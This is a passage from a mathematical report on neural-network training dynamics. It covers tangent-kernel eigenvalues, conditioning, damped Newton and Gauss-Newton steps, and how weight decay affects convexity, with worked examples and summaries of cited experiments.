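The assumption also makes the training time nearly independent of the number of examples. Suppose that $\lambda_j$ falls as $j^{-q}$ with $q>1$. The modes beyond the $J$-th then hold a share of the loss of order $J^{1-q}$. To bring the average loss down to $\epsilon$, gradient descent only has to fit about $\epsilon^{-1/(q-1)}$ modes. The slowest of these has an eigenvalue of about $\epsilon^{q/(q-1)}$, so the number of steps is of order

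$$\frac1\eta\,\epsilon^{-q/(q-1)}\log\frac1\epsilon.$$

With $q=2$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, there are about 100 relevant modes, and the smallest of their eigenvalues is about 0.0001, whether the dataset has a thousand examples or a million.

The rate no longer depends on the smallest eigenvalue, but the theorem still requires a width that grows as a high power of $1/\lambda_{\min}$. This width requirement may be too pessimistic. In the example with three eigenvalues, making the squared components proportional to the eigenvalues reduces the slowest mode's contribution to the exponent from 58 to 1 at $n=10{,}000$.

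### The distance between data points

If two inputs are nearly identical, the smallest kernel eigenvalue is small. The smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix cannot exceed that of any block formed from matching rows and columns. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) applies this to the two-by-two block for the closest pair of inputs. If the diagonal entries are 1 and the off-diagonal entries are $\rho$, the smaller eigenvalue of the block is $1-\rho$. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, two inputs at an angle of 0.1 radians have $\rho=0.979$, so the smallest eigenvalue of $\Theta$ is at most 0.021, whatever the other examples are.

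Lower bounds are harder to prove, because many examples can combine into a slow mode. Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, considered a ReLU network with one hidden layer and $d\ge3$ inputs, trained on points of length 1. If every point is at least $\delta$ from every other point and from its opposite, and the closest two points are at most $\delta'$ apart, then

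$$C_1\Big(1+\frac{d\log(1/\delta)}{\log d}\Big)^{-3}\delta^2\;\le\;\lambda_{\min}(\Theta)\;\le\;C_2\,\delta'$$

with high probability, for constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ and a sufficiently wide network. The smallest eigenvalue is thus somewhere between the closest distance and its square, up to factors that depend on the dimension and on logarithms. For deeper networks whose layers do not widen towards the output, the lower bound falls as $\delta^4$.

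Earlier bounds required the input dimension to grow with the number of examples, but this one holds in any fixed dimension of three or more. The closest two of $M$ random points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions are about $M^{-2/(d-1)}$ apart, because there are about $M^2/2$ pairs and each pair is within $\delta$ with probability of order $\delta^{d-1}$. With 10,000 points in three dimensions, the smallest eigenvalue of $\Theta$ is then between about $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-4}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. In 101 dimensions it is of order 1.

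*On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) applies a bound of this type to inputs of any length. It appends a constant 1 to each input and rescales the result to length 1. Inputs that differ only in length then point in different directions, so the kernel can distinguish them.

### Activation functions and normalisation

Liu and Hui (2023) found in *ReLU soothes the NTK condition number and accelerates optimization* that ReLU activations separate the gradients of similar inputs. The kernel of a very wide linear network has the same condition number as a linear model. A ReLU network has a smaller one, and more ReLU layers lower it further. For two inputs at a small angle $\varphi$, the gap $1-\rho$ is about $\varphi^2/2$ in the linear network, but about $h\varphi/(2\pi)$ in a ReLU network with $h$ hidden layers. The table shows the effect at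 $\varphi=0.01$.

| Network | Gap $1-\rho$ | Condition number for the two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.00005 | 40,000 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 0.0016 | 1,200 |
| ReLU, ten hidden layers | 0.016 | 120 |

The benefit depends on the data containing similar inputs. In the earlier example of 1,000 perpendicular inputs, the condition number is 1 for the linear network. One hidden ReLU layer raises it to about 190, because the ReLU adds a constant component to the kernel.

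Zhao and colleagues tested networks with the leaky ReLU activation, $\max(\alpha z,z)$, on 500 whitened MNIST digits. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes the input features uncorrelated, with equal variance. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1, the linear case, towards 0 consistently improved the conditioning, but at $\alpha=0.01$ the condition number grew with the width. This is probably because they used the usual parameterisation, in which the output weights contribute more and more of the kernel as the network widens. On their own, the output weights of a ReLU network separate similar inputs only by order $\varphi^2$.

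For linear networks, they prove that the condition number of $G$ is at most that of the input covariance matrix times a factor that depends on the weights. Rescaling or whitening the inputs can therefore speed up training. Batch normalisation also clearly lowered the condition number in a linear network with one hidden layer, trained on 1,000 small, unwhitened greyscale images.

### Depth and skip connections

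With one hidden layer, input weights $V$ and output weights $W$, the bound is

$$\kappa(G)\le\kappa(\Sigma)\,\frac{\sigma_{\max}^2(W)+\sigma_{\max}^2(V)}{\sigma_{\min}^2(W)+\sigma_{\min}^2(V)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the input covariance matrix, and $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest singular values. The hidden layer must be wider than both the input and the output.

Width improves the bound because wide random matrices have nearly equal singular values. For $d$ inputs and $n$ hidden neurons, the singular values of $V$ lie roughly between $\sqrt n-\sqrt d$ and $\sqrt n+\sqrt d$, up to a common scale factor. With 100 inputs, the squared ratio of the largest to the smallest is about 9 at $n=400$ and 1.5 at $n=10{,}000$.

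In deeper linear networks the bound contains products of weight matrices, whose singular values spread out as more matrices are multiplied. On whitened MNIST, the condition number at initialisation grew roughly as the square of the depth at fixed width. Widening the layers in proportion to the depth slowed this growth, or reversed it when the ratio of width to depth was large enough. This is compatible with Liu and Hui's result for linear networks, which concerns the limit of infinite width.

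Skip connections replace each weight matrix $W$ with $W+\beta I$. Zhao and colleagues argue that this raises every singular value by $\beta$ and so brings their ratios closer to 1. That holds if $W$ is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, but not in general. For example, if $W=-I$ and $\beta=1$, the sum is zero. Still, their measurements on whitened MNIST and CIFAR-10 support the conclusion, since linear networks with skip connections had lower condition numbers than those without. When the weights are small, this is because $W+I$ is close to the identity.

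*Depth, Not Data* makes the stronger claim that depth alone can split the spectrum. It considers a linear network with $D$ weight matrices and whitened inputs, and a target map with $r$ equal non-zero singular values. The weights start aligned with the target, with the same singular value $\mu$ along each of the $r$ directions and zero elsewhere. Late in training, when $S$ has almost vanished, the non-zero Hessian eigenvalues form two groups, at $D\mu^{2(D-1)}$ and $\mu^{2(D-1)}$, which differ by a factor of $D$.

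The theorem does not describe random initialisation, and the split also depends on the target. The lower group comes from pairing one of the $r$ directions with an input direction that the target maps to zero or an output direction outside the target's range. If the target has full rank and equally many inputs and outputs, no such directions exist and the lower group is empty. The split does not slow training in this example, because the residual has no component along the modes of the lower group and gradient descent does not have to fit them.

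If $\mu$ starts below 1, the largest eigenvalue of $G$ in this model rises during training. Such a rise after initialisation is common in other networks too, so a step size just below the initial limit can later become too large.

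## What the regularisation term does

Damping and weight decay both add a positive multiple of the identity to the Hessian, which raises every eigenvalue by the same amount. Damping changes only the step that a second-order method takes, whereas weight decay changes the loss itself, so training approaches a different minimum. Because the negative eigenvalues of a wide network are small, a small multiple of the identity can remove them. With weight decay, however, even this small multiple can prevent the network from fitting its data.

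### One matrix, two effects

A damped Newton step $z$ solves

$$(H+\delta I)\,z=-\nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\delta>0$ is the damping. If $H+\delta I$ is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive, the same $z$ minimises

$$L(\theta)+\nabla L(\theta)^\top z+\tfrac12z^\top Hz+\tfrac12\delta\|z\|^2.$$

Damping penalises the length of each step, and the penalty resets to zero at each new point. Where the gradient of the loss is zero, the step is zero for any $\delta$, so damping does not move the minima of the loss.

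Weight decay of strength $\mu$ adds $\frac12\mu\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, which penalises the distance from the origin. A Newton step on the new loss solves

$$(H+\mu I)\,z=-\big(\nabla L(\theta)+\mu\theta\big).$$

With $\mu=\delta$ the matrix on the left is the same as before, but the right side has an extra term, so the step is zero at different points. For example, with the one-parameter model $f=\theta^2$ and target 1, a damped method that converges to a minimum ends at $\theta=\pm1$ and fits the target exactly. With weight decay of 0.2, the minima are at $\theta^2=0.9$, which leaves a residual of $-0.1$.

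### Why an undamped Newton step is unsafe

Let $g_j$ be the component of the gradient along the Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$. The Newton step along this eigenvector is $-g_j/\lambda_j$, which increases the loss to first order if $\lambda_j$ is negative. If $\lambda_j$ is close to zero, the step is long even when $g_j$ is small. The Hessian of a wide network has thousands of eigenvalues close to zero, of both signs.

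In the two-layer linear network with $n=10{,}000$, $x=1$, $y=1$ and $f=0$, a single near-zero eigenvalue makes the Newton step far too long. The gradient has length 1.41 and lies almost entirely along the outlier eigenvector. Its component along the eigenvector with eigenvalue $-0.00005$ is 0.007, but dividing this component by the eigenvalue gives a step of length 141.

This Newton step goes exactly to the origin. The network's output is quadratic in the weights, so $\nabla^2f\,\theta=\nabla f$ and $\nabla f^\top\theta=2f=0$. Hence $H\theta=r\nabla f=\nabla L$, and the step is $z=-\theta$. At the origin the output is still 0, so the loss has not changed. The gradient is also zero there, so neither Newton's method nor gradient descent can leave. The same thing happens at every width. A gradient step of length 0.71 from $\theta$ instead would have fitted the example.

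Damping of $\delta=0.1$ is enough to prevent this. The Newton step then has length 0.68 and raises the output to 0.953.

### Levenberg-Marquardt damping and trust regions

Levenberg proposed damping for nonlinear least squares in 1944, and Marquardt rediscovered the method in 1963. It applies the damping to the Gauss-Newton term:

$$(G+\delta I)\,z=-\nabla L.$$

When $\delta$ is large, the step is approximately $-\nabla L/\delta$, a short gradient descent step, and as $\delta$ shrinks it approaches the Gauss-Newton step. Programs usually lower $\delta$ after a step that reduces the loss and raise it after one that does not.

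A trust-region method limits the step length directly, by minimising the quadratic approximation over steps no longer than a radius $\Delta$. It changes the radius according to how well the approximation predicted the loss. Riedl and colleagues point out that the two methods are equivalent when $H+\delta I$ is positive definite, because the damped step then solves the trust-region problem with radius $\Delta=\|z\|$, and $\delta$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the length constraint. In the linear network, $\delta=0.1$ corresponds to a radius of 0.68.

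If $H$ has a negative eigenvalue, the quadratic approximation has no minimum inside the region, so the best step lies on the boundary. The multiplier is then at least the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue, so a trust region provides enough damping without an estimate of that eigenvalue.

### Damping on the scale of G

How much damping a network needs depends on its width. Riedl and colleagues worked this out for networks with one hidden layer and an output exponent $b$ strictly between $1/2$ and 1. They use squared error on a fixed set of $M$ examples and train all the weights and biases. The activation function must be smooth and bounded, like $\tanh$, and no two inputs may lie on the same line through the origin. Each step is $\alpha z$, where

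$$\Big(\frac{\gamma}{n^{2b-1}}\,I+H\Big)z=-\nabla L.$$

The step size $\alpha$ can be 1, and $\gamma>0$ does not depend on the width.

The damping scales with the same power of $n$ as $G$, whose largest eigenvalue is of order $n^{1-2b}$. If the damping shrank more slowly, it would eventually exceed all the eigenvalues of $G$, and each step would change the outputs less and less as the width grew. Riedl and colleagues emphasise that the damping can vanish as the network gets wider, but this is only because the Hessian vanishes too, and the damping's size relative to $G$ stays the same.

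The matrix on the left is positive definite if the damping outweighs the negative eigenvalues of $S$, because $G$ has none. Since the operator norm of $S$ is at most $C\sqrt{L}\,n^{-b}$ for some constant $C$, the smallest eigenvalue is at least

$$\gamma\,n^{1-2b}-C\sqrt L\,n^{-b}.$$

This is positive when

$$\gamma>C\sqrt L\;n^{-(1-b)}.$$

The right side shrinks with width at the same rate as the ratio of $S$ to $G$. For the linear network with $n=10{,}000$, $b=3/4$ and a residual of size 1, the threshold is $\gamma=0.1$. The damping is then $0.1/100=0.001$, which equals the operator norm of $S$.

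The condition must hold at every step, so the proof must also show that the residual stays bounded during training. The constant in the final condition therefore depends on the number of steps and on $\gamma$. For any fixed $\gamma$ and number of steps, a sufficiently wide network satisfies this condition.

### From the step to a kernel

The damped system has one equation for each parameter, so it grows with the width. A matrix identity reduces it to one equation for each training example. Let $D=\gamma n^{1-2b}I+S$ and let $J$ be the stacked Jacobian, so that $G=\frac1MJ^\top J$. Then

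$$\Big(D+\frac1MJ^\top J\Big)^{-1}J^\top=D^{-1}J^\top\Big(I+\frac1MJD^{-1}J^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $D+\frac1MJ^\top J$ from the left and by $I+\frac1MJD^{-1}J^\top$ from the right turns each into $J^\top+\frac1MJ^\top JD^{-1}J^\top$, which verifies the identity. The last inverse in the identity is only $M\times M$. $D$ is large, but with one hidden layer it consists of a small block for each neuron, so its inverse is easy to compute.

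The gradient of the loss is $J^\top r/M$. With $T=\frac1MJD^{-1}J^\top$, the step changes the outputs, to first order, by

$$Jz=-T(I+T)^{-1}r.$$

As the width grows, $S$ becomes negligible next to the damping, and $D$ approaches a multiple of the identity. Let $B=n^{2b-1}\Theta/M$ be the rescaled tangent kernel, which has a fixed limit. Then $T$ approaches $B/\gamma$, and

$$Jz\approx-B(\gamma I+B)^{-1}r.$$

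Riedl and colleagues call the matrix $B(\gamma I+B)^{-1}$ the Newton neural tangent kernel. It has the same eigenvectors as $B$, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $B$ becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\lambda}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, this is the fraction of the residual's component along that mode that one step removes.

### Damping as a spectral filter

Let $\gamma=0.01$ and take the same three eigenvalues as in the gradient-descent example:

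| Kernel eigenvalue $\lambda$ | Fraction removed per damped Newton step | Newton steps to reach 1% | Gradient-descent steps to reach 1%, $\eta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 7 | 459 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 463 | about 46,000 |

Eigenvalues far above $\gamma$ become close to 1. Eigenvalues far below it become approximately $\lambda/\gamma$, so the slow modes evolve as they would under gradient descent with step size $1/\gamma=100$. Gradient descent could not use this step size, because the mode with eigenvalue 1 limits the step size to 2. In this example the condition number falls from 10,000 to 100.

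For this reason, Riedl and colleagues describe $\gamma$ as a spectral filter. Modes with small eigenvalues usually correspond to rapid oscillations in the target function. A small $\gamma$ lets the network learn these modes early, which helps in scientific computing, where fine detail is often part of the solution. If the fine detail is mostly noise, a larger $\gamma$ may protect against overfitting.

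The protection is temporary because the fraction of a component that remains after $k$ steps is $(\gamma/(\gamma+\lambda))^k$, which tends to zero for every positive $\lambda$. Starting from zero output, one damped step on a linear model gives the same fit as kernel ridge regression, which permanently penalises the size of the solution. Later damped steps remove the shrinkage because each penalises only the change from the current parameters, so a damped method can filter out noise permanently only if training stops early.

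In the infinite-width limit, the residual shrinks exponentially with the number of steps for any fixed $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0$ and $\alpha=1$, every eigenvalue of the Newton kernel is 1, and a single step fits all the training data. At infinite width the network is linear in its parameters, so the loss is quadratic and one Newton step reaches the minimum.

The network's width must go to infinity before $\gamma$ goes to zero. In the linear network with $f=0$, the undamped step goes to the origin at every finite width, so widening the network never produces one-step convergence. The theorem does not cover this network, because its activation function is linear, but the example shows why the proof at finite width requires $\gamma>0$.

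### The cost of small damping at finite width

Smaller values of $\gamma$ equalise the modes better but require a wider network. The table assumes that the threshold for positive definiteness is $n^{-(1-b)}$, with a constant of 1.

| $\gamma$ | Removed at $\lambda=1$ | Removed at $\lambda=0.01$ | Removed at $\lambda=0.0001$ | Width needed, $b=0.52$ | Width needed, $b=3/4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
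| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.0010 | 120 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.5 | 0.0099 | 15,000 | $10^8$ |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.5 | $2\times10^8$ | $10^{16}$ |

Positive definiteness is not the only reason for this cost. Small damping also produces long steps, over which the network may no longer be nearly linear in its parameters. At kernel scaling, with $S$ negligible, a root-mean-square residual $s_j$ in mode $j$ contributes a length of

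$$\frac{\sqrt{\lambda_j}}{\gamma+\lambda_j}\,s_j$$

to the step. For $\lambda_j=0.0001$ and $s_j=1$, this is 100 without damping and 0.99 with $\gamma=0.01$. The factor in front of $s_j$ is largest at $\lambda_j=\gamma$, where it equals $1/(2\sqrt\gamma)$. If the total root-mean-square residual is $s$, the whole step is therefore no longer than $s/(2\sqrt\gamma)$.

Suppose that every model Hessian has an operator norm of at most $c/\sqrt n$ along the step. The second-order change in any output is then at most

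$$\frac12\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{s^2}{4\gamma}=\frac{c\,s^2}{8\gamma\sqrt n}.$$

With $c=s=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, this bound is 0.125 for $\gamma=0.01$ but 12.5 for $\gamma=0.0001$. Both problems therefore require $\gamma$ to be large compared with $1/\sqrt n$.

The theorem for finite networks contains the same trade-off. It bounds the gap between the trained outputs and their infinite-width limit by a constant times

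$$n^{-(b-1/2)}+n^{-(1-b)}+\frac{\log(2M)}{\sqrt n},$$

with high probability, and the constant grows as $\gamma$ shrinks. The first term comes from the random initial output, which is zero in the limit. The second reflects how far the weights of each neuron move. The best exponent for this bound is $b=3/4$, where both terms equal $n^{-1/4}$.

### Experiments and limits of the Newton theory

Riedl and colleagues tested the predictions on small regression problems with $\tanh$ networks and $b=0.52$. On 16 samples of $y=2x+0.4\sin(5\pi x)$, the loss after one Newton step supported the prediction that wide, lightly damped networks converge in one step. On a similar target with faster oscillations, the weights of individual neurons moved less in wider networks, as the theory requires.

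The main comparison used a network of 1,000 neurons and 128 samples of a target that combines a straight line with four sine waves. Gradient descent, Adam, damped Gauss-Newton and damped Newton each ran from 100 random initialisations. Damped Newton reduced the loss considerably faster than gradient descent and Adam, both per step and in computing time. It also learned the target's frequencies at more similar rates than gradient descent did.

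These experiments go beyond what the theorem guarantees. At $b=0.52$ and $n=1{,}000$, the first term of the error bound is $n^{-0.02}\approx0.87$, so the bound has barely begun to shrink. The threshold for positive definiteness is about 0.036 if its constant is 1, but the main comparison started with $\gamma=0.0001$. During training, the program multiplied $\gamma$ by 0.8 after each step that lowered the loss, and otherwise rejected the step and doubled $\gamma$. This rule probably did more than the network's width to keep the steps safe.

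The theory covers only networks with one hidden layer, a fixed $\gamma$ and steps computed from the full dataset. Its finite-width guarantee holds for a number of steps chosen in advance, and the required width can grow with that number. The theory also excludes the ReLU, which is neither smooth nor bounded.

### Newton against Gauss-Newton

The Gauss-Newton method drops $S$, so $D$ is just the damping and the matrix is positive definite for any $\gamma>0$. Riedl and colleagues note that their results cover this method as a simpler case. The methods with and without $S$ have the same infinite-width limit, with the same kernel eigenvalues $\lambda/(\gamma+\lambda)$, so including $S$ brings no benefit in that limit. At finite width, including $S$ raises the minimum safe damping, although the Gauss-Newton method still needs some damping to keep its steps short.

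In the linear network, the undamped Newton step goes to the origin. The undamped Gauss-Newton step, taken with no component in the null space of $G$, has length 0.71 and fits the example exactly.

*Error whitening* explains the advantage of Gauss-Newton in terms of the network's outputs. Under gradient descent, each component of the residual $r$ decays at a rate set by its kernel eigenvalue. Under Gauss-Newton with squared error and very small steps, the residual changes at the rate $-r$ if the kernel matrix is invertible, so every component decays equally fast. The same is true of the Newton kernel at $\gamma=0$, but the Gauss-Newton result does not require a wide network. With $S$ included, the eigenvalues of the kernel no longer cancel exactly.

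*Error whitening* reports experiments in supervised learning, differential equations and reinforcement learning. The table shows results from the first two. In the regression task, a network with six layers of 50 neurons learns a sum of two products of sine waves in two dimensions. In the Allen-Cahn task, the network approximates the solution of a differential equation that describes phase separation. The MNIST task is to classify digits with cross-entropy loss.

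| Task and measure | Gauss-Newton | Newton | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with fourth-power loss, mean squared error | $1.7\times10^{-9}$ | $1.6\times10^{-4}$ | $9.9\times10^{-4}$ |
| Regression with log-cosh loss, mean squared error | $1.4\times10^{-9}$ | $2.5\times10^{-4}$ | $2.9\times10^{-5}$ |
| Allen-Cahn equation, mean squared error | $5.1\times10^{-9}$ | 0.50 | 0.091 |
| MNIST, test accuracy | 84.9% | 92.4% | 97.7% |

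On regression, Gauss-Newton's error was about 100,000 times smaller than Newton's. On the Allen-Cahn equation, Newton failed to train at all, even with twice as many steps.

Newton's method in these experiments differed from the damped version in the theory. The program used a low-rank approximation of each matrix, set negative eigenvalues to zero and chose the step length by a line search, which tries several lengths and keeps the best. Newton's failures therefore cannot come from uphill steps along negative eigenvalues, but small positive eigenvalues from $S$ may still have distorted the steps. Along Newton's training path, the effects of the Newton and Gauss-Newton steps on the outputs had a cosine similarity of only 0.24 at a loss of 0.01, and 0.65 at a loss of 0.00001. (A value of 1 would mean the same direction.) With 50 neurons per layer, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.14, so these networks are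 too narrow for $S$ to be negligible.

Newton beat Gauss-Newton only on MNIST. The cause is probably the curvature of the cross-entropy loss rather than the missing $S$. As predictions become confident, the matrices $A_i$ approach zero, and inverting $G$ amplifies errors in the corresponding directions. A variant that replaces every $A_i$ with the identity also omits $S$, but it reached 98.1%, the best result. *Error whitening* suggests that $S$ may have partly compensated for the near-zero eigenvalues in Newton's method. Explicit damping might have done the same for Gauss-Newton.

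Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, measured how few steps a Gauss-Newton method needs to train language models. They used transformers with up to 150 million parameters. At each step they replaced the model with its first-order expansion and the loss with a quadratic approximation, then minimised the result with Muon, an existing optimiser, without forming $G$ explicitly. They chose the step length by line search.

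With very large batches, Gauss-Newton reached a validation loss of 3.25 in 54 steps, a version of it that ignored the curvature between layers took 78, and SOAP, the best existing optimiser tested, took 292. The experiments started after a warm-up with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, so they do not describe the Hessian at random initialisation.

These results show that steps without $S$ can work very well in a language model, but not that they work better than steps with $S$, because Abreu and colleagues did not run Newton's method. To test whether the quadratic approximation to the loss discards anything useful, they also kept the full cross-entropy on the linearised model, which made little difference. This tests the effect of higher derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. It does not test the effect of $S$, which contains second derivatives of the network, because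 both versions leave $S$ out.

Abreu and colleagues also tried a penalty on the squared size of the parameter update. They call it a weight decay term, but it is damping in this report's terminology because it penalises the step rather than the parameters. They found the line search essential for stable training.

### Weight decay and local convexity

With weight decay, the Hessian of the full loss is $G+S+\mu I$. For a loss that is convex in the outputs, the curvature along any unit vector $v$ satisfies

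$$v^\top(G+S+\mu I)v\ge\lambda_{\min}(S)+\mu.$$

If $\mu$ exceeds the size of the most negative eigenvalue of $S$, the regularised loss has positive curvature in every direction. It is then locally strongly convex, meaning that its curvature near this point stays above a positive constant. In a wide network at kernel scaling, a weight decay $\mu$ of order $|r|/\sqrt n$ is enough. For the linear network with $n=10{,}000$ and a residual of size 1, $\mu$ must exceed 0.01.

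Weight decay also prevents an exact fit. At a minimum of the full loss, $\nabla L=-\mu\theta$, so the gradient of the training loss $L$ is zero only if all the parameters are zero. At any other minimum some residuals remain, so $S$ need not be zero.

In the coordinates $p$ and $q$, the minimum of the linear network has $q=0$ and $r=-\mu\sqrt n$, as does any stationary point with non-zero output. With $\mu=0.001$ and $n=10{,}000$, the output is 0.9 and the residual is $-0.1$. The eigenvalues of $S$ are $\pm0.001$, so the negative ones cancel the weight decay exactly. The full Hessian has one eigenvalue of 0.018, 10,000 of 0.002 and 9,999 of zero. The zero eigenvalues correspond to rotations of $p$, which change neither the output nor the penalty.

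At $\mu=0.01$ the formula gives a residual of $-1$ and an output of 0. For this and any larger weight decay, the only minimum is at the origin. Weight decay large enough to make the loss strongly convex at initialisation therefore also stops this network from learning anything. Damping of the same size would not prevent learning, because it does not move the minimum.

### Milne's convex region

A convexity result for deeper networks comes from Milne (2018), in *Piecewise Strong Convexity of Neural Networks*. It assumes ReLU activations, no biases, a single output and squared error, but makes no assumption about the distribution of the data. Let $h$ be the number of hidden layers, $R$ an upper bound on the length of the inputs and $\|W\|_*$ the largest operator norm of any weight matrix. Milne proves that the curvature of the training loss along any unit vector is at least

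$$-\sqrt2\,h(h+1)\,R\,\|W\|_*^{\,h-1}\sqrt{L}.$$

The bound comes from $S$ alone. Weight decay makes the full loss strongly convex on the set where $\mu$ exceeds the magnitude of this bound by a fixed margin. The convexity is piecewise, meaning that it holds within each region of parameter space where no neuron switches on or off for any example, but not necessarily across the boundaries between regions. Every local minimum in the set is isolated. Milne also gives a condition on $\mu$ under which the set contains all global minima of the full loss.

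For linear networks, Milne shows that the set contains no stationary point except the origin. A short calculation extends this to local minima of the ReLU networks. Without biases, multiplying all the parameters by $t>0$ multiplies the output by $t^{h+1}$. Where the network is twice differentiable, this implies $\nabla^2f(x_i)\,\theta=h\,\nabla f(x_i)$. At a stationary point the average of $r_i\nabla f(x_i)$ is $-\mu\theta$, and therefore

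$$S\theta=\frac1M\sum_ir_i\,\nabla^2f(x_i)\,\theta=-h\mu\,\theta.$$

So $S$ has an eigenvalue of $-h\mu$ at every such point except the origin. Since $h\ge1$, weight decay never exceeds the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue of $S$ at these points, so they lie outside the convex set. The same argument applies to local minima on the boundaries between regions, because scaling all the parameters does not switch any neuron on or off. Therefore, if the set contains all the global minima, the origin is the only one. At a useful minimum, the remaining positive curvature along $\theta$ must come from $G$.

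The convex set can still contain part of a training path. Milne trained a network with two hidden neurons to fit $y=x/4$ on 100 points between $-1$ and 1, with a weight decay of $\mu=0.4$. Over 1,000 runs, on average, 87% of the decrease in the full loss came after the path entered the set. But the weight decay here is strong enough to drive the weights to zero. With one hidden layer, the output is at most $\frac12R\|\theta\|^2$ in magnitude, so the origin is the only stationary point whenever $\mu$ exceeds $R$ times the root-mean-square target, which is about 0.14 in this example.

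In larger networks, Milne found the bound difficult to satisfy without losing test accuracy, and instead measured the curvature along the gradient during training. This curvature was positive throughout all 20 runs of a 22-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, and throughout 19 of 20 on CIFAR-100. In a small convolutional network on MNIST, it was positive for about 80% of the decrease in loss.

Positive curvature along the gradient does not make the loss convex, because other directions can still have negative curvature. Weight decay also does not explain the measured values, which are twice the curvature and were mostly above 8. The weight decay coefficient would have to be about 4 to account for them. The measured curvature more likely comes from $G$, which usually dominates along the gradient.
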